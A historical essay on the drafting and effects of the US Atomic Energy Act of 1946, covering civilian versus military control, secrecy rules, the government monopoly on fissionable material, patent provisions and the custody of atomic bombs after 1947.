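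On March 14 Truman said that the military had an important part to play and the commission should consult it, but that full responsibility should rest with a civilian group "directly responsible to the President". Because he was commander in chief and had charge of the nation's security, he said, a civilian board under him would not hamper the armed forces in their proper work. He was making a claim about the presidency as much as about soldiers and civilians, although reporters recorded it as the latter.

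The scientists' side therefore wanted more presidential control than the War Department did. People who had complained for years about government interference in their laboratories backed a bill that let the President replace the whole commission at any time. These views were compatible because they wanted the President to have firm control over bombs and fissionable material, with little control by anyone over basic research.

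The petition had already partly identified a weakness in this arrangement. Voters can judge a President's handling of atomic weapons only if they know something about it, and S. 1717 left most facts about the weapons secret. The bill also relied on the President to want civilian custody. A President who preferred to give the bombs to the army could have appointed commissioners who agreed with him, even though they all had to be civilians.

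Truman never quite endorsed the bill by name that afternoon. When a reporter asked whether he supported McMahon's position, he offered a copy of his February letter. Another asked whether an amendment Vandenberg had just proposed would satisfy him, and Truman said he had not read it.

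## Senator Vandenberg's middle position and the final compromise

Arthur Vandenberg's amendment, which Truman had not read on March 14, took a position between the War Department's and the scientists'. Vandenberg accepted that civilians should run atomic energy and also wanted the armed services to have a guaranteed voice and somewhere to appeal if the civilians ignored them. Truman had said much the same that afternoon, but the first McMahon bill did not require the commission to consult the military.

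Vandenberg's position met Groves's best objection, which was about the small military role. Officers who plan a war need to know how many bombs exist and what the next ones will do, but they can learn this without having a vote on university research.

### The Canadian spy case

The senators on McMahon's committee saw the problem largely as one of guarding a secret. According to Time's *The Congress*, they argued for five months and agreed only that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted there was no secret to guard. They disagreed about whether soldiers or civilians should guard it, so a spy scandal was bound to affect them.

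News of a Soviet spy case in Canada broke on February 16, 1946. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and the Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State James Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the Manhattan Project, had passed information about it to Soviet agents.

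The case was good evidence that the Soviet Union was spying on the project and would probably continue, but poor evidence that soldiers kept secrets better than civilians, because Nunn May had spied while Groves was in charge of security. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Groves could fairly have answered that Nunn May worked for an ally. Still, senators who wanted a stronger military role now had an argument the public could easily follow, and McMahon's bill was easier to attack because its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information".

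The committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and reversed its starting point. Ordinarily a document is open until an official classifies it, but the final text defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish. The definition did not depend on who had produced the data or whether the government had paid for the work. Lawyers later called such information "born secret".

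The heaviest penalties went beyond anything in the May–Johnson bill. A person who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Disclosure with reason to believe that the data would injure the country or help a foreign one carried up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Because these offenses required a guilty purpose or a reason to expect harm, and no prosecution could begin without the Attorney General's express direction, a student who published something harmless was at less risk than one might assume from the penalties alone. But the FBI now had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the Commission's employees and of anyone a contractor wanted to give restricted data, with exceptions for emergencies and for people already working on the project.

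The act also cut off allies by barring the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Britain and Canada had contributed people and technology to the wartime project, and Roosevelt had promised cooperation in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which the Senate had never seen. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had known of the agreement. Secrecy within the American government helped produce a law that excluded the country's closest partner, and Britain went on to build its own bomb.

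### From "common defense" to "military applications"

In March the committee adopted Vandenberg's amendment over McMahon's opposition. The amendment created a military board that the commission would have to consult on any matter the board considered related to the common defense and security. Supporters of the McMahon bill protested that this would give the armed services a say in the whole field.

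The text of the act supports them. Its first section makes "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security" a condition on all development and use of atomic energy. A board with a right to be consulted on anything related to that objective could have claimed an interest in fellowships, medical isotopes or a foreign scientist's visit. The board would have had no vote, but it could have appealed repeatedly, and the commission might have started clearing its decisions with the officers first to keep its work moving.

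Vandenberg then accepted a narrower text. The body became the Military Liaison Committee, and its subject became "military applications". Congress gave examples in the act: bombs at every stage from design to storage and use, the supply of fissionable material to military research, and secrecy about how atomic weapons are made or used. This removed most civilian research from the officers' reach, but not all of it. The Commission had to consult on matters "which the Committee deems" to relate to military applications, so the officers still decided what counted as military.

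That discretion was probably unavoidable. If the Commission had decided which matters were military, it could have kept an embarrassing matter from the officers by calling it civilian. The protection against an overreaching committee was that it could demand information, make recommendations and appeal, but could not block a decision.

McMahon sent the amended bill to the full Senate on April 19 with the report *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717* (McMahon, 1946). The Senate passed it on June 1 by voice vote, with no recorded opposition. Papers Past's *Atomic Power*, a press report from Washington the next day, described an agreed bill with sponsors in both parties. It said the liaison committee could protest to the President against any action infringing national security. In fact, the committee could protest only through a service secretary and only about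 a military application.

### The House puts an officer on the Commission

The House sent the Senate's bill to the Military Affairs Committee, where Andrew May was still chairman. May (1946) presented the committee's version on July 10 in *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717*, and some members attached minority views. The committee had reopened the question that Bush and Royall had debated a year earlier. According to SNAC's *Correspondence Relating to the House Amendements to Senate Bill 1717, 79th Congress*, the committee's amendment allowed the President to appoint two military officers to the five-member Commission and required him to appoint at least one.

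Individuals and organizations wrote to the Senate's special committee asking it to defeat this amendment and restore the Senate's text. The surviving file of their letters fills six inches of shelf. Helen Gahagan Douglas, the McMahon bill's sponsor in the House, defended its provisions for sharing scientific information. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that open research could preserve the country's lead in science.

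She lost at least one close vote on that subject. On July 19 the House voted 99 to 94 to strike the Senate's provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other nations, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946). Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, had argued that the provision amounted to a promise in advance to give away industrial secrets. Fewer than half of the 435 members voted.

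The next day the House passed the bill, 265 to 79. The vote does not show how many members favored civilian control. Time reported that the House version put a military representative on the Commission, so many of the 265 may have voted for the bill because it included an officer. The 79 who voted against it did not necessarily support the army, since a member could have opposed the bill for its government monopoly or its patent rules.

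A conference committee then met to reconcile the House and Senate bills. Vandenberg, whose name was attached to the military's role in the bill, led the senators who refused to put an officer on the Commission, and the House backed down. His refusal was consistent with his support for a military role. An officer on the Commission would have voted on every question, including the civilian ones, while remaining subject to orders from his own service. He would also have had only one vote in five on the questions that mattered most to the services. The liaison committee gave the services no vote, but on bombs it was worth more than a seat because it gave them a route to the President, who could overrule all five commissioners.

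Gosling records that the conference removed most of the House's substantive amendments. The promise to share industrial information returned in the act's statement of purposes, but only for once safeguards existed. One House demand may have survived in a different form. One subsection of the act permits a serving officer to direct the Commission's Division of Military Application, and another requires the director to be a member of the armed forces. The permission would have been unnecessary if the requirement had been there from the start, so the two passages probably date from different stages of the bargaining.

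Andrew May reported the result to the House in *Atomic energy act of 1946, conference report to accompany S. 1717* (1946), dated July 25. Both houses approved the text the next day, according to AIP. The official photograph of Truman signing the act, which the National WWII Museum reproduces, includes Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in the Senate.

### The Commission as enacted

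The 1946 Act provides for five full-time commissioners, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. It does not explicitly require them to be civilians, but relies on the old statute that kept active army officers out of civil office. The May–Johnson bill would have waived that rule for the administrator and deputy, while the Act waives it only for the director of military application. A retired general could still become a commissioner, which is consistent with Truman's letter of February 2.

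The scientists' side gave up most on the removal of commissioners. The President could now dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", rather than at will. The same grounds protected members of the Federal Trade Commission in the Supreme Court's 1935 decision. The senators adopted this model even though Harold Smith had told them it did not suit an agency that managed plants and judged no cases.

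The terms of office further reduced the President's control over the commission. The first commissioners' terms all ended on August 1, 1948, two years after the signing. Their successors' terms would expire one per year from 1949 to 1953, and every later term would last five years. A new President who took office in January and waited for terms to expire would need more than two and a half years to appoint three of the five members. Staggered terms protect a long reactor program from sudden changes of direction, as the May–Johnson bill's drafters had wanted, but they can also leave a new President with a majority that disagrees with him.

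Staggered terms were supposed to keep the Commission out of electoral politics, but they could not begin until the Senate confirmed nominees, and 1948 was an election year. Truman renominated all five commissioners that year for the staggered terms. Republican leaders kept the Senate from considering the nominations, and Congress instead extended all five commissioners' terms by two years. In his statement of July 3, Truman objected that the extension was not in the public interest but signed it because the program needed even limited continuity (Truman Library, 1948).

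Congress gave the President control over particular decisions instead of the power to dismiss commissioners easily. At least once a year, he had to determine how much fissionable material the Commission would produce. The Commission could make bombs only to the extent that he expressly consented and directed, again at least once a year. He could also order it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Of the four powers, the Commission held ownership and, at first, custody, but shared production decisions with the President. The act created no new authority over use, which stayed with him as commander in chief.

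This was a sensible exchange, because a President who must approve the program every year has to look at it regularly. A President who can only dismiss commissioners has to wait for a disagreement and then start a public fight. But a yearly signature can become a formality, especially if only the people who prepare the document understand it.

The President also appointed the general manager, who ran daily operations. Smith had asked for this, but Congress made the post weaker than he wanted. The general manager would perform whatever functions the Commission delegated, and the Commission could advise the President on hiring or removing him. He earned $15,000 a year, the same as every commissioner except the chairman, who earned $17,500.

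The general manager oversaw four divisions, which handled research, production, engineering and military application. The Commission appointed all four directors, including the military officer who headed the Division of Military Application. He kept his military rank and pay, and the Commission paid him the difference between that pay and a director's $14,000 salary. An officer thus managed bomb work inside the civilian agency, but he had only the powers that the Commission delegated to him.

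The act also gave part-time experts a role. The General Advisory Committee had nine members, whom the President appointed "from civilian life" for six-year terms, also staggered at first. They met at least four times a year, received $50 a day and advised on scientific and technical matters. Groves had argued that the most eminent people would serve only part-time. In line with his point about recruitment, the act let such people serve part-time, but it gave them no authority over the plants.

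Congress also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to supervise the Commission, a larger version of the joint committee Vandenberg had wanted in 1945. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Every bill concerned mainly with atomic energy went to the committee, which could hire its own experts and compel witnesses to testify.

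The wartime arrangement explains why members of Congress wanted a Joint Committee with access to the program. Millard Tydings, a Maryland Democrat on McMahon's committee, recalled in 1947 that General George Marshall had once asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars without saying what the money was for. As Pry quotes him, the senators asked whether a billion would be enough. As a senator, Truman had also begun to investigate the project, but Stimson persuaded him to stop. The Joint Committee partly answered the scientists' complaint that a secret agency could hide its mistakes. Voters still could not see the program, but the committee's eighteen elected members could, and they did not depend on the President for their seats. Their access did not guarantee that they would restrain the program.

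### How an appeal reached the President

To see how the Military Liaison Committee's powers worked, suppose that in 1947 the Commission planned to take plutonium set aside for weapons research at Los Alamos and use it in an experimental power reactor.

The Commission would have to tell the committee about the plan while still considering it, because the act required it to keep the committee's officers informed of all military matters "before it". Few could dispute that the matter was military, since the act lists the allocation of fissionable material for military research. The officers, whom the Secretaries of War and the Navy had assigned in whatever number they liked, could then object in writing. The commissioners would have to consult them but could reject their advice.

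If the commissioners went ahead, the officers could refer the dispute to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, provided they concluded that the plan was adverse to the responsibilities of either department. Only a Secretary who agreed with the officers could then take the case to the President, but one was enough. The Secretary of War could do so alone, for example, even if the Secretary of the Navy sided with the Commission because he thought the reactor might lead to a submarine engine. If neither Secretary agreed with the officers, the appeal ended.

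The President's decision was final. He would probably be judging a plan that affected his orders, since he had already set the year's plutonium output and approved the year's bombs. If the Commission's plan made his weapons program impossible, he could reject it for that reason alone. If there was enough plutonium for both, he would have to choose between a better bomb later and a reactor sooner, a political choice that an elected official should make.

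No officer could stop the Commission by himself. A civilian Secretary had to adopt his complaint, and an elected President had to uphold it. But the commissioners could not suppress the complaint either, which gave them a reason to settle most disagreements early. The act left a gap by not requiring the Commission to wait while an appeal was pending, so the Commission could have moved the plutonium before the President ruled. That would have been unwise, because the President could order the material delivered to the armed forces.

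The officers could appeal the Commission's "failure to act" as well as its actions, so they could object if it neglected a weapon they wanted. In return, they had to keep the Commission fully informed of all atomic work in their own departments. The President could authorize the armed forces to make atomic weapons themselves, and without this duty the Commission might not have known about a competing program.

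The 1946 Act took its full-time board from the first McMahon bill. Its rule on removal is closer to the one in the War Department's bill, and its secrecy penalties are harsher than those in either bill.

| | May–Johnson bill | First McMahon bill | 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Terms | Long or indefinite | No fixed term | Five years, staggered, after a first period ending in August 1948 |
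| Removal | President's power limited | At the President's pleasure | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Military role | Officers eligible as administrator and deputy | No reserved post or review body | Officer heads Division of Military Application; Military Liaison Committee can appeal |
| Custody | Civilian custody not guaranteed | Commission | Commission, unless the President orders delivery |
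| Secrecy | Commission writes the rules; prison and fines for breaking them | Basic results circulate freely | Data restricted until released; death or life imprisonment for the gravest offenses |

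## The government monopoly on fissionable material

The May–Johnson bill, the first McMahon bill and the 1946 Act differed over who should sit on the commission and who could dismiss its members, but hardly over ownership. All three made the government the owner of fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Even some critics of the legislation accepted this. The Congressional Record (1946) for July 17 prints a resolution in which the American Bar Association endorsed a civilian commission to control atomic energy, "its materials, material sources, production, and weapons", but rejected the proposed patent rules.

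Many members of Congress disliked the monopoly. Forest Harness, an Indiana Republican, told the House that the bill gave an executive agency more sweeping power than any other proposal Congress had considered. Dewey Short, the Missouri Republican who managed the debate for the minority, called part of it "state socialism". But Harness's alternative also meant government ownership. He wanted to send the bill back to committee and rely on the President's war powers in the meantime, which would have left the same plants and material with the army.

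The monopoly was easier to establish because the government already owned nearly all of the atomic industry, and Congress did not have to seize any plants. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 2*, a chapter from a critical history of American nuclear power, puts the public investment at more than $2.2 billion. To create a private industry, Congress would have had to sell Hanford and Oak Ridge, and the most likely buyers were the few large companies that already ran them. A member who believed in competition could therefore reasonably prefer a public monopoly to a private one. Jerry Voorhis, a California Democrat, answered Short that the bill assured every American business an equal opportunity to benefit from atomic energy.

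The monopoly also had a technical reason. Carl Durham, a North Carolina Democrat, told the House that for every pound of plutonium made at Hanford, fission released about 10 million kilowatt-hours of heat, which the Columbia River carried away. A power company that ran a reactor for that heat would also get the plutonium. Durham concluded that the public interest required controls on power reactors.

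Congress could also regard the arrangement as temporary. In the act's first section, it called for strengthening "free competition in private enterprise" and predicted that the law would need revision. The Commission had to report to the President whenever a civilian use became practical, so that Congress could decide how to let industry in.

### Plants, materials and licenses

Section 4 made it a crime for any "person" to own a plant that produced fissionable material, or to produce the material without authority. Congress defined "person" to include companies, universities, foreign governments and every agency of the United States except the Commission, so the ban covered the army. The President could authorize the armed forces to make atomic weapons, but they could not own a plant like the one at Hanford. An ordinary violation carried up to five years in prison. Anyone manufacturing such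 a plant, or an important part specially designed for one, needed a license unless the work was for research.

The Act made one exemption from government ownership. A laboratory could own a production facility that was useful for research if the Commission believed the facility could not produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time".

Durham's figure illustrates roughly how the exemption would work. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 13 pounds of plutonium, and making that much releases about 130 million kilowatt-hours of heat. A 10-kilowatt research reactor would need roughly 1,500 years to make it, a 1,000-kilowatt reactor 15 years, and one of Hanford's original reactors, designed for 250,000 kilowatts, about three weeks. The Commission could safely leave the 10-kilowatt reactor to a university and would have to own anything like Hanford. The 1,000-kilowatt reactor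 was a matter of judgment, because Congress never defined a reasonable period. The exemption also depended on what the operator could produce, so the Commission could arguably count several small reactors with one owner together. It also had to inspect exempt facilities frequently.

Section 5 of the Act automatically made all fissionable material in the United States, existing or future, the Commission's property. The Commission could let former owners keep possession of the material, but only the Commission could own it. It owed them compensation and set the amount. An owner who thought the amount too low could collect half of it and sue for more.

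The Commission could also expand what it owned, because fissionable material included anything it determined could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. John Anderson, president of the National Patent Council, which represented small manufacturers, asked what would happen if copper turned out to be fissionable. He feared that a whole industry would come under the control of five appointed men overnight. Copper was a poor example because it cannot sustain a chain reaction, but he was right that the Commission could take over a newly discovered fissionable material without asking Congress.

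Congress regulated uranium and thorium ore less strictly than fissionable material. A miner could dig up ore without a license but needed one to sell, deliver or export more than trivial amounts. The government wanted people to look for uranium, so owners did not have to report deposits still in the ground, and the Commission could guarantee prices in advance. The Commission could also buy or condemn ore and mineral land. On public land, the government reserved the uranium and thorium for itself, subject to existing claims. Private parties could thus own mined uranium until someone enriched it or turned it into plutonium.

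Section 7 required a license for almost any use of fissionable material or atomic energy outside research and medical treatment. Before licensing a new kind of use, the Commission had to report on its probable social, political, economic and international effects. The President would send the report to Congress, and the Commission then had to wait 90 days, not counting adjournments of more than three days. During the wait, Congress could block the license only by passing a law, which the President could veto.

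The Commission issued licenses for a fixed period and could revoke them. It could not grant anyone an exclusive license. If a license might help a company build a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions to prevent that, after consulting the Attorney General.

### A contractor, a university and a power company

General Electric was running Hanford when the Commission took over in January 1947. The Commission owned the reactors, the uranium in them and the plutonium they produced. The President decided how much plutonium the country would produce that year, and the Commission instructed the plant accordingly. General Electric's employees did the work, but the company could not keep or sell any plutonium, and it needed permission to subcontract. It also had to submit reports, allow frequent inspections and follow the Commission's safety and security rules.

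General Electric could still refuse the job by declining to renew its contract, as DuPont had done. The Commission could then look for another company, without competitive bidding if it certified that national defense required this. It would have had more trouble replacing the trained staff. According to Power Magazine, the army's inventory at the handover listed about 38,000 contractor employees, 3,950 civil servants and fewer than 2,000 soldiers. The Commission's own count was higher, but contractor employees far outnumbered government employees in both.

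Civilian control of production therefore meant that a small federal staff supervised private companies, much as Groves's officers had. Ownership gave the Commission the right to give orders and to take the work elsewhere, but the contractors still held most of the practical knowledge of how to run a reactor. The army had depended on contractors in the same way, and the transfer to civilians did not end that dependence.

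A university that wanted a small sample of plutonium for a chemistry experiment had to apply to the Commission and explain what it planned to do, but research did not require a license under section 7. The Commission could supply the sample free or charge for it, and kept title either way. The Commission could not give any applicant enough for a weapon. If the university used the sample for another purpose or ignored the safety rules, the Commission had to take it back.

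The Commission could refuse a university's request for plutonium if it judged the university a security risk, if the laboratory lacked safety equipment, or if the government needed the plutonium. But Congress had directed the Commission to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread independent research, "to the maximum extent practicable". Universities could challenge a refusal in court under the new Administrative Procedure Act, but they would probably have lost most cases because the grounds for refusal left so much to the Commission's opinion.

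If the same university had built a small exempt reactor, it would have owned the reactor, but the Commission would have owned the traces of plutonium that formed inside. The Commission would have owed the university compensation if the research had been privately financed.

The law restricted the power company most. Its reactor would have made plutonium along with heat, so section 4 reserved the reactor for the Commission. Section 7 also barred the Commission from licensing any activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, apart from the research and production that sections 3 and 4 allowed. Even if all five commissioners had supported the project, they could not have approved it, and the company would have had to persuade Congress to change the law.

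The 90-day procedure thus did not apply to the civilian use that interested industry most. The company could try to become a contractor at a government reactor, or it could buy surplus power from one under a contract requiring reasonable resale prices. It might also have sought a license for a reactor that consumed fissionable material without making more. Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, suggested that the Commission might license a device such as a small reactor to drive a ship, though they admitted that in 1947 a layman could only guess.

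### The patent dispute

Newman had also been counsel to McMahon's committee, so the two drafters' article is partly a defense of their own work. They began from a conflict between patents and secrecy. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description complete enough for a skilled person to copy the invention, so an ordinary patent on a better way of extracting plutonium would have published the method.

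The Manhattan District had used patents. Captain Robert Lavender, the patent adviser to Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, told the senators that the government had filed applications covering the bomb itself. Lavender had filed them because he expected many outsiders to apply after the first explosion, and the first applicant would have an advantage in any dispute. The senators were more worried about how many people could open the separate safes where the Patent Office kept the applications.

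Section 11 replaced this arrangement with rules that varied by the use of the invention.

| Invention | Patent rights | Payment to the inventor or owner |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons | None; existing patents revoked | Compensation for a revoked patent; possible award for a new invention |
| Useful for those purposes and for others, such as a high-vacuum pump | Valid only for the other uses | Compensation for an existing patent; possible award for a new invention |
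| Used in atomic research, such as a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) | No rights over use in that research | Compensation for existing patents only |
| Civilian device that uses atomic energy or is essential to its use | Valid, but the Commission could open it to license holders | Reasonable royalty |

Inventors had to report anything useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons to the Commission within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. A board of Commission employees considered claims for payment. Applicants could appeal the result to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the court had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

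The rules for civilian devices caused the most anger because they included compulsory licensing. Once the Commission declared a patent "affected with the public interest", anyone who held an atomic energy license could use the invention in the licensed work by paying the owner a royalty. The owner could not refuse, and the Commission set the royalty if the two sides disagreed.

Harness told the House that the country would lose the benefits of exclusive rights, which he said encourage people to invent and to disclose their inventions, persuade investors to risk money on untested products, and force competitors to find different ways of doing the same thing. Under compulsory licensing, he argued, a competitor could wait for someone else to succeed and then pay a royalty without having shared the cost of the failures. Fritz Lanham, a Texas Democrat who had sat on the House Patents Committee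 for more than 20 years, said the section would "sovietize" the patent system. Anderson predicted a black market in which foreign agents bought inventions from resentful Americans. According to Newman and Miller, a former assistant commissioner of patents told a House committee that the section came from the Soviet constitution.

Newman and Miller had a good answer for plutonium and weapons. A patent on a device in either field would have been worth little, because under the rest of the act nobody could build or use the device without the government's permission, and the government was the only lawful customer. An older statute already allowed the government to use patented inventions and let a court set the payment. But Newman and Miller went too far when they wrote that the inventor was "assured of a reward". The act requires compensation for a patent that the government revokes, but for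 a new invention it provides only that the Commission "may grant" an award.

Supporters of compulsory licensing pointed out that Britain had allowed it since 1883, and argued that without it, the owner of one essential part could hold up everyone whom the Commission had licensed to build a machine. Harness had a stronger case here than on weapons, because civilian inventors expected private customers and the rule did reduce the value of their patents. The Commission was allowed, but not required, to consider an inventor's development costs when it set a royalty. But public money had paid for nearly all the research behind these inventions, which made exclusive private rights harder to justify than in an ordinary industry.

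The drafters also mistakenly exempted medical patents, in effect, from compulsory licensing. Only holders of a section 7 license could benefit from compulsory licensing, and medical treatment needed no such license. An inventor might therefore have to share an atomic battery for a reasonable royalty but could charge whatever patients would pay for an atomic cancer treatment. The Commission's only remedy was to buy or condemn the medical patent.

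Lanham offered a substitute that Lavender and the National Patent Council supported. It would have let the Commission buy patents, or condemn those that affected national security, and return them once the danger had passed. Inventors would still have had to report any weapons they invented. But the substitute contained no general ban on patenting methods of producing plutonium, so the Commission would have had to act against each one in time to keep it secret. Newman and Miller record that the House adopted a substitute from the most senior Democrat on the Patents Committee after its chairman, and they noted with some relish that the same House had voted for the death penalty for leaking secrets.

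The conference committee restored the Senate's version. The blog Atomic Insights describes a 90-minute speech in the committee by Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, who argued that only the Senate's text would both protect secrets and serve the taxpayers who had financed the field. Atomic Insights suggests he may have had a private motive, because he had run an oil company and had a stake in oil shale. That is thin evidence, given that the full Senate had already passed the section without recorded opposition and Millikin's stated reasons were the ones its other supporters gave.

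Atomic Insights also argues that the patent rules discouraged all commercial investment in atomic power until 1954. Industry did invest little, but they were probably not the main reason. Even with full patent rights, a company could not have owned a power reactor, and most of the Commission's money and material went to weapons.

### Secrecy and the break with Britain and Canada

The rules on restricted data strengthened the monopoly by keeping outsiders from learning how to build their own plants. They covered production and power as well as weapons, so a company outside the program could not legally learn enough to design a competitive reactor. A business usually had to work for the government program to get that information.

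The act made no exception for Britain and Canada, the wartime allies that had helped build the bomb. Canada had supplied uranium as well as scientists. The act banned the exchange of industrial information with other countries and prohibited the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government. It also barred Americans from taking part, even indirectly, in producing the material abroad.

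Britain believed the United States had promised to continue full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to this in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York, a year after the Quebec Agreement. According to exq.pages.dev, an online encyclopedia, the American copy of the Hyde Park agreement disappeared among Roosevelt's papers after his death, and American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

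The ban delayed the British program and made it more expensive, because Britain had to build its own reactors and separation plants. Britain still tested a bomb in October 1952. Canada started a large research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, in 1947. Atomic Insights notes that both countries were working on power reactors when Millikin argued in 1949 for continuing to withhold information from them. By then the ban was also keeping American engineers from regularly exchanging information with two capable programs.

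### From ownership to licensing

In 1954 Congress dropped the rule that had stopped the power company. The House passed a new Atomic Energy Act by 231 votes to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28, and President Dwight Eisenhower signed it on August 30. Companies could now build and own power reactors under a Commission license. They could also gain access to restricted data about power and patent methods of producing nuclear energy and fissionable material. The act allowed more exchange with other countries, as part of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. The Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb by then, so there was no longer an American monopoly on the bomb to protect.

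The government gave up its monopoly on owning reactors, so a company could own its power station. But the Commission still owned the enriched uranium the reactor used and the plutonium it produced. The company leased the fuel and needed permission to hold it.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits the 1954 law with helping the United States lead in nuclear technology, because it let companies commercialize the technology under a single federal regulator. But the private industry grew slowly. Power Magazine counts only a handful of nuclear power plants in the country twenty years after the war, more than a decade after private ownership of reactors became legal. Lifting the 1946 ban on private nuclear power did not make it profitable, because reactors were expensive and had to compete with coal, oil and gas.

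The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on August 26, 1964, let companies own enriched uranium and plutonium, ten years after Congress had let them own reactors. The act also phased out the leasing of fuel for power reactors by mid-1973. From 1969, a utility could buy its own uranium and pay the Commission to enrich it. The government kept the enrichment plants, and companies still needed a license to possess the material. A utility could now own more plutonium, in its used fuel, than the Nagasaki bomb had contained. Congress had banned such ownership in 1946 but accepted it in 1964 because it had come to rely on licenses and inspections to keep the material out of weapons.

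## Who held the finished bombs, 1947 to 1967

While Congress slowly opened the government's monopoly on fissionable material to industry, successive Presidents transferred the Commission's finished bombs to the armed forces. They needed no new law, because Section 6 of the 1946 Act let the President "from time to time" direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the services "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense".

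Congress made civilian custody the starting point but did not make it permanent. Truman had to transfer every existing weapon to the Commission, but section 6 let him return any number to the military at any time, without declaring an emergency or getting the Commission's agreement. "Use" in that section could mean dropping a bomb, training a crew with one, or storing one at an air base. The section did not settle who could order an attack, since, as The President and the Bomb points out, it concerns only custody.

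The Commission treated the clause as a provision for emergencies. In April 1950 the Defense Department's general counsel concluded that the President could transfer complete bombs and that no law prevented the department from receiving them. The wording fits his reading better, so civilian custody would last only as long as Presidents wanted it.

### Thirteen bombs in pieces

The fullest account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top-secret study, since declassified in part, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). Its compilers worked for one side of the dispute, but they reproduced many of the original letters and agreements.

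On April 3, 1947, three months after the Commission took over, its members briefed Truman on the stockpile. The United States had about 13 bombs. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble one. The written report left the number blank. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told Truman the number aloud, and Truman was shocked at how small it was.

The services had meanwhile formed the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint unit under General Groves, to train personnel and prepare for atomic operations. Groves suggested that the Commission and the Secretary of Defense ask the President to transfer all the weapons. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Lilienthal replied that the Commission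 held the bombs under an executive order, which only the President could change.

Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, made the technical argument for keeping the bombs in civilian hands. He said the bombs were complicated and needed frequent testing and maintenance, and that the specialists who did this work also learned from it how to improve the design. He doubted that military personnel could become skilled enough to do it. In February 1948 the Commission's scientific advisers agreed that there were sound technical reasons to delay transferring the bombs to the military.

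Donald Carpenter, a former vice president of the Remington Arms Company, replaced Brereton that spring and looked for a compromise. His committee defined custody as separate tasks, including counting, guarding, inspecting and repairing the weapons, and lending them out for training and scientific study. Carpenter thought the services could already do everything except observe the weapons to improve their design, and he proposed giving the Commission access to the bombs for that purpose. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

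### The meeting of July 21, 1948

Kenneth Nichols, now a general and Groves's successor at the Special Weapons Project, wrote the services' main argument. He argued that the President was responsible for the country's defense and that his orders should run in a single line to the units that would fight. A weapon "controlled by two masters" might fail to arrive because of confusion, even if everyone was loyal and careful. Planners also needed to know exactly where the bombs were and what condition they were in.

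The argument over custody became urgent when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on June 24, 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, while the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On July 21 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman for the entire stockpile. The meeting lasted fifteen minutes, according to Lilienthal's diary entry in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948).

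Alex Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs the discussion in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, his book on Truman and the bomb. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause mistakes and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews had to handle a weapon regularly before they could rely on it. He also argued that custody would let the services place bombs closer to the aircraft that would carry them, and that the services' experience would help the designers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and all three service secretaries supported him.

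Lilienthal repeated that only the Commission had the necessary expertise, but he mainly argued from principle. He told Truman that custody was a question of national policy that the President had thought about more than any other living man. According to the diary text at the National Security Archive, the Commission's side also cited the delivery clause and assured Truman that they could transfer the bombs effectively if he declared an emergency.

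Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, then compared the bomb to merchandise that a manufacturer improves after hearing from its customers. Truman answered that it "isn't a military weapon", because it was used to kill "women and children and unarmed people". He said they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, who had helped draft the War Department's bill in 1945, objected that 98 percent of the atomic energy money went to weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

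The Defense Department continued to disagree with Truman on this point. It argued in a declassified paper, hosted by the human-rights group ICAAD, that atomic weapons were "not basically different from other weapons" because each was one part of a system of forces, plans and equipment.

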